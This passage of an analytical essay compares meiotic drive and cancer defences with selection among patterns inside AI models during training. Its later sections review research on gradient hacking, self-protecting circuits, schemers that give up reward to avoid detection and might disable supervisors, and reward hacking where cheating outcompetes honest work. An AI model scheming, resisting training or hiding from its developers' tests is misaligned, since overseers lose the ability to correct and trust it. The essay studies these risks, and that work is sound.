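In these models, suppression fails if it reduces the organism's fitness more than the distortion does at its strongest. It also becomes unreliable as the cabal approaches half the genome, especially if each distorter requires its own suppressor. The models don't cover drivers like *t*, which gain by disabling rival sperm without needing to distort a bodily trait.

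*Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) studies such drivers, using the model in which they reduce fitness only in homozygotes, and finds that selection for suppression can be much weaker. With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.525, the driver settles at 50 percent. By the paper's formulas, a suppressor on another chromosome then gains only about 0.125 percent per generation, so even a tiny fitness penalty would stop it from spreading. A suppressor right next to the non-driving version of the gene gains 2.5 percent, because it is nearly always inherited with that fitter version. A weak driver may therefore be most easily suppressed by its immediate neighbours, even though far more genes lie elsewhere in the genome.

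In Scott and West's model, a suppressor immediately restores its carrier's own fitness. In Veller's, it leaves homozygotes as sick as before and only reduces how often the driver gets into the next generation, so the suppressor benefits later, by ending up in slightly healthier offspring.

### How much drivers leave behind

Drive is more common than biologists used to think. Presgraves and colleagues report that researchers have found it in virtually every major group of plants, animals and fungi studied closely in the laboratory. Many drivers probably remain undiscovered, because a transmission advantage of 1 percent can matter greatly over many generations yet be very hard to detect in breeding experiments.

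Some of this evidence supports the idea of a parliament of genes. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a driver called *Dox* can make more than 80 percent of a male's offspring female, but a suppressor usually silences it. Scott and West add that natural populations of this species with stronger distortion also tend to have stronger suppression. Crosses between fly species also reveal hidden distorters by separating them from their suppressors.

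But suppression doesn't always end the conflict. *Dox* belongs to a family of genes that has grown to around 18 copies in three closely related species over roughly 250,000 years, and different suppressors target different members of it. Other drivers have acquired inversions, flipped stretches of chromosome that block recombination. Without them, recombination can separate a driver from the genes that protect its carriers, creating what Martí and Larracuente call "suicidal" combinations. The *t* haplotype has five inversions, which keep its parts together but also make it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations from the inverted stretches.

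Suppression can also create a lasting dependence. Male *Drosophila melanogaster* with a gene called *Stellate* are sterile if they lack its suppressor. Males with both or neither are fertile. The suppressor's only benefit to the fly is protection from *Stellate*, but if the suppressor is lost while *Stellate* remains, males become sterile.

None of this contradicts Scott and West's main claim that traits usually stay near their best values for the body, since a suppressed driver has little effect on traits. This does rule out the more optimistic reading that the genome reliably gets rid of its selfish genes. Like *t*, an old driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has no known suppressors, and Presgraves and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

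### Credit as the counterpart of transmission

In a learner, fair credit is the closest counterpart to fair transmission. Suppose two habits contribute to each of the cook's dishes and normally share the praise equally. The cook also has a habit of telling the head chef that speed saved the evening. Hurrying then gets a fraction *k* of the praise whenever it contributes alongside another habit, and it lowers the total praise by a fraction *c*.

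While hurrying is rare, it spreads relative to the other habits if 2*k*(1 − *c*) is above 1, just as a driver does. If it gets 60 percent of the praise, it can spread as long as it reduces the total by less than a sixth. Praise then strengthens the habit that is making the cook worse. Once hurrying is common, it has few rivals left to take credit from, but the food is still worse.

Unlike the self-protecting drive P, hurrying gains by raising its own growth factor at its rivals' expense. One drive could do both.

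| In a genome | Closest counterpart in a learner | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis | Credit that matches each drive's contribution | Meiosis gives both copies an equal chance, whatever they contribute |
| Meiotic driver | A drive that takes credit from its rivals | A driver needs a rival copy of the same gene |
| Recombination | Exchange of drives between copies of a learner | Ordinary learning has no such step |
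| Suppressor | A drive that cancels the distortion, such as asking who did what | It has to arise within a single learner |

### Gradient hacking

Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, compares meiotic drive with *gradient hacking*, in which part of a model acts to steer the model's training. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, presents the comparison as speculation and distinguishes two kinds.

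In one kind of resistance to training, training produces a model that pursues its own goals. The model infers that further training might change those goals and adjusts its performance to prevent this. Elmore considers cancer the closest biological parallel. In the other kind, some circuits happen to resist rewriting, so they last, and over time they may acquire better ways of resisting without any planning. Elmore expects this mainly where updates don't reach part of a model, or where disturbing a circuit would make the model perform worse, and likens it to meiotic drive.

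In the terms used for drives, a circuit that resists rewriting is like P, so it only partly resembles a meiotic driver, which spreads by getting more than its share of transmission. A circuit that other circuits depend on may also be hard to change simply because it is useful. A circuit would be more like a driver if it made training strengthen it for results that other circuits produced.

The difference Elmore stresses most is that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination. Recombination keeps giving genes new partners, so a gene does well in the long run only if it works in many different bodies, and a group of genes can't easily stay together to exploit the rest. In a network, the same circuits can train together from start to finish. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, prevents a circuit from always relying on the same partners, but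 the partners return in the next step.

The lack of recombination is less of a handicap than this suggests. Recombination also helps selection act on genes separately, which backpropagation already does for weights. Martí and Larracuente point out that in asexual organisms, all genes share the organism's fate. Because genes are not divided unequally among offspring, a driver has nothing to distort. Sexual reproduction creates the opportunity for meiotic drive as well as some of the defences against it.

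### Lessons that don't depend on recombination

The condition for a rare driver to spread also applies to any learner in which a drive can influence how credit is assigned. Backpropagation on a fixed set of examples leaves little room for such influence, because a circuit can't alter the calculation of its own effect on the error. Reinforcement learning leaves more, because a model's behaviour helps determine which answers it learns from. A drive that kept its rivals' answers from appearing would prevent those rivals from receiving credit without altering the calculation.

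Scott and West's condition for a suppressor to spread also holds in a learner. By the time their suppressor appears, every individual already carries the distorter, so the growth factor doesn't depend on recombination. If the cook's claims about speed lower the praise by 5 percent, a habit of checking who did what should spread as long as the checking itself lowers the praise by less than that. The kind of suppressor Veller describes, whose benefit comes later, has no such advantage in a learner, because that benefit comes entirely from inheritance. We should therefore expect learning to correct drives that reduce reward now, but not those whose harm comes later or never affects the reward.

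The argument from numbers is weaker. A suppressor can arise in any of thousands of genes in any member of a large population, while ordinary training changes a single set of weights. Gradient descent partly makes up for this by adjusting every weight that could reduce the present error, including those of the harmful drive. But having more weights gives no protection against a drive that causes no present error. The mouse example suggests another safeguard, comparing whole learners, since competition between males limited *t* where no suppressor is known to have done so.

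Suppression in a learner could also leave the original drive in place. If one circuit exactly cancels the effect of another, removing either would no longer reduce the error, although weight decay might slowly shrink both. Later training that removed only the cancelling circuit would then bring the old drive back, much as crossing two fly species can reveal a driver that neither species showed.

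## How bodies suppress selection among their own cells

The cells of a body, like a learner's drives, gain and lose share within one lifetime, whereas selfish genes spread over many generations. Cells mutate as they divide, and mutants that divide more often or survive longer leave more descendants. Biologists call this *somatic evolution*, and cancer is its best-known result. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* notes that many hallmarks of cancer, such as insensitivity to signals that stop growth, are "selfish-cell" traits that selection among cells favours. A healthy body largely suppresses this selection, but its cells never quite stop competing.

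Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) describe a simple case in *Precancer*: the lining of the mouse oesophagus, where the dividing cells form a single layer. On average, half of their daughter cells keep dividing, while the other half mature, move to the surface and wear away, so a normal lineage has a growth factor of 1.00. If a mutation raises the fraction that keeps dividing to 51 percent, the growth factor becomes 1.02, and after about 350 divisions the mutant's *clone* (all its descendants) averages a thousand cells. Mutation usually weakens a cell, just as revision usually weakens a drive, but a body is most at risk from the rare mutation that makes a cell multiply faster.

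### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

For *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (2018), Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in 844 small samples of oesophagus lining from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. The tissue looked normal under the microscope, but the average cell carried several hundred mutations in donors in their twenties and over 2,000 late in life. Clones with a *NOTCH1* mutation covered 1 to 6 percent of the lining in the three donors under 40, and about 30 to 80 percent in five of the six older ones.

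Chance alone could not have produced this pattern. The researchers compared mutations that alter a protein with silent mutations, which don't. Mutations that change one building block of a protein were 2.2 times as common as expected without selection, so selection accounts for about 55 percent of them (1.2 of every 2.2). Mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected, so selection accounts for about 88 percent of those.

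Selection of this kind can use up the variety it acts on. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, cite an estimate that 20,000 to 200,000 stem cells supply a young person's blood, but fewer than 20 do by age 75. They propose that a person's cancer risk stops rising once a few clones dominate a tissue. In support, they show that after cancer in one kidney, the yearly risk in the other stays almost constant for decades. This fits their proposal but doesn't show whether a few clones dominated those kidneys.

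### Peto's paradox

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977 that large animals do not get far more cancer than small ones, although with so many mutant cells they should. Humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but do not get cancer orders of magnitude more often (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025, *Paradoxical indeed*).

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, shows the size of the puzzle with a simple formula. If each of *C* cells has an independent chance *p* of becoming malignant, the animal's risk is

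1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*.

Suppose 1 percent of mice got cancer. An animal with 1,000 times as many cells would then have a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent, even if it lived no longer than a mouse.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reject the paradox in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* because larger species got more cancer in their comparison of 263 species. But the increase is small. Simons puts it at roughly 2.5 to 7 percent over an increase in body mass of about 3,000-fold, where the formula predicts that cancer would be nearly certain. The disagreement is mostly about what the paradox claims, since Butler and colleagues also conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger.

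### What each defence changes

| Defence | Change to the selection model |
|---|---|
| DNA repair | Lowers the mutation rate |
| Stem-cell hierarchy | Cuts the rounds of copying in each lineage, and gives most dividing cells a growth factor below 1 |
| Small compartments | Shrink the population that one clone can take over |
| Programmed death | Sets the growth factor of damaged cells to zero |
| Cell competition | Lowers the growth factor of weak cells that have stronger neighbours |

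Lower mutation rates explain part of Peto's paradox. *From mice to humans* compares colon tissue from 16 mammal species. Long-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year, so all the species had similar totals by the end of life.

Hierarchies work by keeping lineages short. If one stem cell produced a million mature cells one at a time, it would divide a million times, and the last mature cell would inherit the mutations from every division. A branching tree of cells needs only about 20 divisions to reach a million, but it can't replace cells throughout life. Derényi and Szöllősi (2017), in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*, prove that a hierarchy can do both. Stem cells divide rarely, and each level of their descendants produces new cells at about twice the rate of the level before. If a stem cell's descendants include *N* mature cells over a lifetime, no lineage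 needs more than

log₂(*N*) + 2

divisions, which is about 22 for a million cells. Once the tissue is mature, each stem cell divides only about 1.44 times on average.

The hierarchy also removes mutants that arise outside the stem cells. Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi (2022), in *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation*, call this *washing out*. Intermediate cells mature faster than they renew themselves, and cells from the level below replace those lost. If each level produces cells γ times as fast as the one below, and each mutation offsets this loss by a fraction *s* of the cell's division rate, a mutant lineage needs about 1/[*s*(γ − 1)] mutations to escape. With *s* at 0.1, it needs ten mutations when γ is 2 and four when γ is 4.

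Real tissues have fewer levels than the ideal hierarchy. With ten levels instead of twenty, a lineage that leads to a million cells is shortest when γ is about 4, which weakens washing out. Keeping γ at 2 would preserve washing out but require the stem cells to divide more. Demeter and colleagues suggest that evolution stopped short of the ideal because of a drift barrier, meaning that selection among bodies becomes too weak to improve the tissue further once a cancer is rare or occurs mainly after reproductive age.

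Dividing a tissue into compartments limits the damage when a mutant takes over. The lining of the colon consists of small pits called crypts, each with its own few stem cells. According to *Cancer Evolution*, growth-promoting mutations take over a compartment of *N* cells at a rate of *N* times the mutation rate times the fixation probability. For a 10 percent growth advantage, the Moran formula gives a fixation probability of 9.1 percent among 1,000 cells and 14.8 percent among ten. A hundred crypts of ten cells would therefore have about 1.6 times as many takeovers as one population of 1,000, but each takeover would affect 1 percent of the tissue instead of all of it.

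Programmed cell death makes some mutations lethal to the cell. The gene *TP53* triggers the death of heavily mutated cells, and elephants have about 20 copies of it. However, Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016) report in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* that extra *TP53* activity made mice age prematurely.

Unlike the other defences, cell competition uses selection instead of restraining it. Fruit-fly cells with only one copy of certain growth genes can build a fairly normal fly by themselves, but neighbours with two copies eliminate them. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that disrupting this competition makes flies age early, while strengthening it makes them live longer. But competition can also favour cells that harm the body by multiplying. *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular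 Competition* presents a mathematical model in which bodies live longer and get cancer later if their cells alternate between competing and cooperating.

### Mutant clones that remove tumours

*NOTCH1* mutations are far less common in the corresponding oesophageal cancers, about 10 percent of which carry one, than in the healthy tissue around them, even though the *NOTCH1* clones in human tissue look like an early stage of cancer. To investigate what such clones do, Colom and colleagues gave mice drinking water with a mutagen found in tobacco smoke, which produced a patchwork of mutant clones and hundreds of microscopic tumours. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Testa, Castelli and Pelosi, 2023) reports 588 tumours ten days after treatment and 42 after 18 months.

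The evidence is strong that the clones pushed the tumours out. Neither cell death nor a halt in cell division explained why the tumours disappeared, and mice without a working immune system lost them just as fast. In some mice, the researchers switched on a mutation in scattered cells, which blocked Notch signalling in those cells and made them strong competitors. Tumours in these mice disappeared faster, in proportion to how far the new clones had spread. In other mice, a drug blocked Notch signalling everywhere, which removed the clones' advantage, and more tumours survived.

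Selection among cells protected the mouse because the winning cells were harmless. *Cell competition* describes an earlier experiment in which cells with the same mutation replaced the entire lining of the oesophagus. Once no normal cells remained, the balance between dividing and maturing returned, and the mice were healthy and had no tumours there a year or more later.

Other successful clones are dangerous, such as *TP53* mutants. Martincorena and colleagues found these mutants in 5 to 10 percent of cells in the healthy human oesophagus, and over 90 percent of the corresponding cancers carry a *TP53* mutation. Which cells win can depend on conditions. In mouse experiments described by Testa and colleagues, low doses of radiation favoured *TP53* mutants over normal cells, and adding an antioxidant reversed the result.

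Competition also selects among the tumours. In Colom's mice, over 98 percent of the tumours that survived for a year carried a mutation in *Notch1* or *Atp2a2*, another strongly selected gene, and the survivors kept growing. Nobody yet knows whether mutant clones remove tumours in people.

### Suppressing winners lets losers accumulate

Selection among cells is unpredictable, but Hindersin and colleagues show that removing it would also have drawbacks for the body. They consider a tissue whose layout cancels all differences in growth, so that every mutation has the same fixation probability, 1/*N*. The Moran formula gives the following comparison for ten stem cells.

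| Mutant | Chance of takeover with selection | Chance of takeover without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Divides twice as fast as normal | 50% | 10% |
| Divides half as fast as normal | 0.1% | 10% |

Suppose one mutation in a hundred is of the fast kind and the rest are the slow kind. Of every 100 mutations, on average 0.6 take over with selection and 10 without it. Removing selection cuts takeovers by fast mutants from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises takeovers by slow ones from 0.1 to 9.9.

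Hindersin and colleagues calculate that full suppression reduces the total only if more than 1/*N* of all mutations are advantageous, assuming that advantageous mutations would nearly always take over without suppression. When they would take over only half the time, as in the table, the threshold is about 20 percent instead of 10.

Slow mutants matter because a tissue full of them can fail, as in aplastic anaemia, where the bone marrow stops making enough blood. A harmful mutation may also become dangerous when combined with a later one. *The evolutionary trade‐off between stem cell niche size, aging, and tumorigenesis* similarly concludes that small groups of stem cells can limit tumours but speed up ageing. Some layouts, such as a ring in which cells replace only their neighbours, can hold back both kinds of mutant, but Hindersin and colleagues find that the effect is small.

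Bone marrow seems to suppress selection among its stem cells. *A theory of evolutionary dynamics on any complex population structure* (Kuo, Nombela-Arrieta and Carja, 2024) used images of bone marrow to model which stem cells can replace which. The resulting networks strongly suppressed selection, but less so when they contained fewer stem cells, which may mean that the suppression weakens with age.

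### Defences for a learner

Cells reproduce, but there is no good evidence that drives do, so these defences apply to a learner only by analogy. The closest counterpart of a stem cell is a protected component that changes slowly. The cook could keep a written method for sauces, revise it a few times a year, and start from it each evening instead of from the previous night's improvisation. If each copying revises 1 percent of a habit, 80 percent of the original habit survives 22 copyings, but only 0.004 percent survives 1,000. In a network, some weights could change rarely while others adapted quickly. However, useful corrections would also reach the protected part slowly, and a bad drive that got into it would be as well protected as a good one.

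A limit on how far one disposition can spread would work like a crypt, or like the separate kitchen sections that confined the damage from the cook's joking. Such limits are hard to build into a network because situations share weights. Capping how fast any drive can gain share is easier, but it has the trade-off that Hindersin and colleagues describe. The cap would slow the best habits along with the worst, and sampling drift would let more poor habits accumulate.

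Periodic resets from a kept copy would undo selection instead of slowing it. The self-protecting drive P starts with 1 percent of the combined influence of P and drive A, and needs 119 evenings to match A. If the head chef could restore the cook's original habits every 20 evenings, P would never get much above 2 percent, but each reset would also erase anything useful the cook had gained since the last one. Updating the copy to the cook's current habits each time would avoid that loss, but it would also preserve P's gains. The chef could instead add only habits that passed an inspection, and the copy would then be as reliable as the inspection.

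The mouse experiments suggest strengthening a harmless rival instead of suppressing all competition. A habit of asking diners for their opinion might take share from the habit of brushing off complaints. The strengthened habit would have to be harmless even if it took over.

### What a single learner may lack

Eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, the germ line, which competition among cells in the oesophagus can't affect. Each child starts anew from a single fertilised egg. Mutations in the germ line do pass to children, but the clones that cover an old person's oesophagus die with that person. A learner that always continues from its latest state has no such restart. A saved copy provides one only if someone made it before the unwanted drive appeared.

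Selection among whole bodies also shaped the defences, because animals that died of cancer early left fewer offspring. This selection takes time, and Compton and colleagues point out that cancer defences may lag behind when body size evolves rapidly. Dogs may be an example, since breeders changed their size quickly. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that larger breeds die of cancer more often, although larger mammal species do not appear to.

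A single learner is not part of a population in which better defences could evolve, so its designers have to supply them. Selecting among many trained networks could help, but it would miss a drive that does its damage after the comparison ends, much as natural selection does little to prevent cancers that appear after reproductive age.

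## Models of self-perpetuating patterns in AI training

To protect a learner from unwanted drives, designers need to know which drives its training favours. Since 2020, writers on AI forums and a few research teams have modelled training as selection among patterns inside one system. For each model, we can ask what the population, growth factor and revision are, and whether a pattern prevails because it brings more reward or because it is revised less.

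### Demons in imperfect search

johnswentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface with many dimensions. Some bumps happen to grow taller as the ball rolls beside them. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows whichever steers it more strongly, and that bump goes on steering. Eventually the ball may creep along a winding valley with high walls, although much lower ground lies nearby. The post calls the patterns that confine the ball *demons*. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

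1. The search is imperfect. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its present position, so it can't detect a steep drop behind a small bump.
2. Some features of the surface affect where the search goes next.
3. A feature that steers the search well at one point tends to steer it well further on.
4. Features compete, because the search can follow only one of them when they push in different directions.
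5. The search therefore travels more and more along features that are good at steering it, whether or not they lead to low ground.

The first two premises are true of any practical training method. The third matters most because it corresponds to heredity. If a bump's height were unrelated to its height a little further on, winning once would give it no later advantage. johnswentworth thinks demons probably wouldn't form on a surface of random noise, but admits to not knowing what measurable properties a surface needs. So the argument shows that demons are possible, but not whether the error surface of a real network produces them.

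Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not yet an optimiser. He argued that an explanation of demons has to show them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. johnswentworth, replying to another reader, took no position on whether demons are intelligent. The optimiser in the argument is the process of selection among many patterns, which keeps the ones that steer best.

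That reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought up EURISKO, an early AI program that invented its own rules of thumb. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, so the program used it more often. This resembles the cook's habit of telling the head chef that speed saved the evening. Kokotajlo doubted that any other rule would have displaced this rule. In that case EURISKO had only got stuck on the first such rule it reached, and no competition was improving the rule.

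Ngo raises a good objection to treating demons as agents with plans, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that selection can make patterns better at perpetuating themselves. For example, the *t* haplotype in mice spreads by damaging rival sperm, even though it makes no choices.

### Tessellating hills

A reader of the post built a simulation, called tessellating hills, to see whether a demon would form under ordinary gradient descent with some added noise. The quantity to minimise was

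*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + ε Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · splotchⱼ(*x*).

The first term rewards the search for increasing *x*₀, without limit. Each of the 16 "splotches" is a pattern of hills, made from five random waves, that repeats across the whole surface. The height of pattern *j* is proportional to the coordinate *x*ⱼ. With ε at 0.0025, the hills are low near the starting point, where all the coordinates are zero.

For about 2,500 steps, *x*₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of hill patterns began to push the search in directions that made those patterns taller, and their coordinates grew quickly. After about 4,000 steps, the search was stuck in a valley and *x*₀ almost stopped rising. Tall hills stop the search because they can reverse the slope along *x*₀. If we replace all the patterns with a single wave, *A* sin *x*₀, that slope is −1 + *A* cos *x*₀, which always points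 the search forwards when *A* is below 1. When *A* is above 1, hollows form that trap the search.

The population is the set of hill patterns, and each pattern's growth depends on how strongly it pushes the search along its own coordinate. This push increases with the pattern's height, so growth is roughly proportional to size, as in the replicator equation. But the patterns never change, so there is no revision. The combination that took over resembles a coalition because its members strengthened one another.

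The result is weaker evidence for demons than it looks, because multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate guarantees that moving in a certain direction strengthens a certain pattern. When a reader pointed this out, the author agreed that the model was contrived and provides little evidence about how common demons are.

It is also unclear whether the patterns competed. Another reader got the same behaviour with only one hill pattern, so there was nothing to select among. The author then found a set of random waves that produced no demon, and took this as a sign that selection still mattered. A third reader replied that the ridges in that set lay at right angles to *x*₀, a coincidence that becomes very unlikely with more dimensions. The search may simply get caught on the first ridge that isn't at right angles to its path.

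### The behavioural selection model

In Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, a cognitive pattern's fitness is the extent to which the actions it leads to cause it to have influence later. The model works out the consequences of those actions using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

In the main example, an AI learns to write code. Its actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly a second model rates the work, and the reward is the sum of these two scores. Training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, which gives those patterns influence when people use the finished AI. That influence can lead to other outcomes, such as long-term power. To judge a motivation, we find its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would also increase the pattern's later influence.

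Three kinds of motivation come out equally fit:

| Kind | What it pursues | Why training strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or later influence itself | It aims directly at what gets it selected |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that requires influence | It seeks reward now as a means to that goal |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Together, the aims happen to produce maximum reward |

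The motivation the developers intended may be less fit than all of these. If a test contains a mistake, an AI motivated to write correct code gets less reward than one motivated to pass the test.

Since reward can't separate the three kinds, the outcome depends on priors, which here means everything other than selection that makes a motivation likely. One source is early training on human text, and current models still behave largely as that training taught them. A single general motivation might take fewer parameters to store than a collection of narrow ones, but narrow rules might be faster to use. Another argument is that schemers are likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which networks training tends to produce. The objection is sound, because the number of such goals matters little if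 training almost never produces any of them.

In the basic graph, patterns compete only on growth because reward is the only route to later influence. The model then adds developers who test an AI and retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. For example, they might credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. A pattern that seeks reward accepts the offer and exposes itself, while one that seeks influence refuses, giving up reward to avoid removal. The self-protecting drive P makes the same exchange. However, the model combines the effects of reward and removal in "later influence" and has no separate number for how quickly a pattern is revised.

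The 2026 follow-up post concedes the omission of reflection, which Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had already pointed out. The post also predicts that AIs will pass motivations to one another through a process like human culture once they can work for long periods without accumulating errors. It explains why equally fit motivations are worth distinguishing. Two AIs may both cheat on tests in training, but one that cheats to gain power could later try to disable its supervisors, while one with a narrow habit of cheating probably wouldn't.

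Another reader asked what happens if an AI keeps learning while people use it. The suggested answer was to choose a moment and ask which patterns have influence then. This works as a definition, but calculating the answer would require tracking growth and revision round by round up to that moment. Mallen and Shlegeris's model is also hard to apply to training that depends on its own history. If early penalties stop an AI from trying some way of cheating, a subtler version that would have earned more reward may never appear.

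### When several motives earn the same reward

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* tested the idea in real language models, and presents its mixture of fixed policies as a special case of behavioural selection. Its main experiment trained a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical, and the model used each name about half the time.

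The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A and fell from 40 percent to zero on B, although it had the knowledge to answer both. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Rewarding correct answers on B raised the use of Chinese on A from 40 to 95 percent, even though the reward never depended on the language.

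A third experiment produced what looks like resistance to training. Each of three policies answered questions labelled up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused any labelled later. The 2024 policy initially accounted for 78 percent of the model's answers. After training on questions labelled 2025, the 2025 policy accounted for 81 percent, and after training on questions labelled 2026, the 2026 policy accounted for 96 percent. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero throughout. Refusing future questions survived both rounds of training, without any mechanism to protect it, because all three policies did it and no training question penalised it.

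Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* applies similar mathematics to motives that earn the same reward. Its simulated AI has an ineffective way of thinking, plus an aligned one and a misaligned one that perform equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Under ordinary policy gradient, whichever of these two starts out more common gains on the other, as the initially favoured answer did among equally correct ones. The reward curves look the same across runs, so nobody watching training could tell which motive had become dominant.

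Starting shares can affect which action gains for a while, even if rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80 percent of the time and cheating always succeeds, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Suppose 80 percent of attempts fail at first, 15 percent are honest and 5 percent are cheating. The average reward is 0.17. Policy gradient raises each action's score by its share times its advantage, which is 0.15 × 0.63, or 0.095, for honest work and 0.05 × 0.83, or 0.042, for cheating. The score for honest work therefore rises faster. Later, when 95 percent of attempts are honest and 5 percent are cheating, the average reward is 0.81, so honest work is slightly below average and cheating gains on it. Under exact updates cheating always wins in the end, but training may stop before then.

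In both models, the population consists of whole policies or motives, and average reward determines their growth. Neither model includes revision of the policies or motives, which stay fixed while their weights change.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* lets the competing patterns improve with practice. It asks when reinforcement learning should produce a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward, as opposed to one that has simply learned to do each task well. Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts at a task involve such reasoning. They earn an average reward *s*, while the other attempts earn *l*, which the post calls local skill. The overall average is

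*R* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*.

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. If *z*, *x* and *y* are the scores behind *p*, *s* and *l*, and each follows the gradient of *R* at its own speed, we get

d*z*/d*t* = α₁*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*),

d*x*/d*t* = α₂*p* · *s*(1 − *s*),

d*y*/d*t* = α₃(1 − *p*) · *l*(1 − *l*).

In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads while it earns more than local skill. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The speeds α are the *learnabilities*.

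On a single task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start with the higher reward and spread before local skill catches up, or it may start level but improve so quickly that it soon earns more. For example, a cook who wonders what the head chef wants may do no better than the others on the first night, but could still end up with the most praise by learning faster. In this second case, a drive's growth factor changes as the drive improves, whereas in the earlier models it was fixed or depended only on the drives' shares.

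When training covers many tasks, practice on one can affect the others. Reasoning about reward might help with almost any task, while a local skill such as seasoning soup doesn't help with pastry. In the simulations, training on more varied tasks therefore made reward-seeking more likely to take over. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it needed to take over, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also appeared when tasks varied at random and influenced one another according to their similarity, provided reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

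Our own rough calculation shows where such a line could come from. Suppose all the learnabilities are 1, *s* stays at 0.6 while reward-seeking is rare, and *l* starts at 0.2 on every task. Suppose also that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between *N* tasks, but the skills don't transfer. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of about *N*(*s* − *l*). Added up over training until *l* reaches *s*, the gap *s* − *l* comes to about 1.86, so reward-seeking becomes common only if *N* is more than about 1/(1.86*p*), with *p* at its starting value. That is around 54 tasks if reward-seeking starts in 1 percent of attempts and 540 if it starts in 0.1 percent.

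This result depends heavily on the learning rule. The factor *p* in the first equation comes from ordinary policy gradient and puts rare actions at a disadvantage. If the choice between the two kinds of attempt followed the replicator equation instead, and the skills improved as before, three or four tasks would be enough in either case.

*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. It sorts all attempts into two kinds and assumes that gains in local skill don't help attempts that involve reasoning about reward. A reader added that the model ignores the drawbacks of this extra reasoning, which may not be worthwhile if reward-seeking relies on local skill anyway.

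The post proposes to test the toy model by building small language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure how far each skill transfers. A training curve that fits a sigmoid would not be enough to show that the skills improved in the way the toy model assumes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives both sigmoid and straight-line laws, as approximations over a limited range, from a different model, in which training selects among reasoning strategies after the quality of the answers has stopped changing.

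There is some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages reasoning about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This fits the toy model but does not show whether the variety of tasks caused the increase. It is also hard to determine why a model seeks reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any test led one model to reason at length about the test's real purpose, and that observers could interpret this reasoning in nearly any way.

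### Higher reward or less revision

| Model | Population | What determines growth | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demons in imperfect search | Features of the surface | How well a feature steers the search | Not specified |
| Tessellating hills | 16 patterns of hills | The push a pattern gives along its own coordinate | None |
| Behavioural selection model | Cognitive patterns | The later influence their actions cause | Included in later influence |
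| Mixtures of policies or motives | Fixed policies or motives | Average reward and, under ordinary policy gradient, current share | None |
| Toy model of reward-seeking | Attempts with and without reasoning about reward | The same, but rewards improve with practice | None |

In the mixture models and the toy model of reward-seeking, selection favors patterns only for earning higher reward, though a head start helps. Skills change in the toy model, which makes a pattern better at earning reward but never turns it into a different pattern.

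Demons come closer to self-protection. A tall hill pattern keeps the search from leaving the region where that pattern is strong, much like a drive whose protection works only once it is common. But the pattern wins by steering the search, and neither the argument nor the simulation lets patterns differ in how quickly they are revised. The behavioural selection model includes the possibility that a pattern gives up reward to avoid removal, but has no equation for when the exchange is worthwhile.

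None of these models includes a separate revision rate for each pattern, so they can't be used to test the reduction principle or find an error threshold. They also have no unorganised pool and no robust patterns that keep working after revision.

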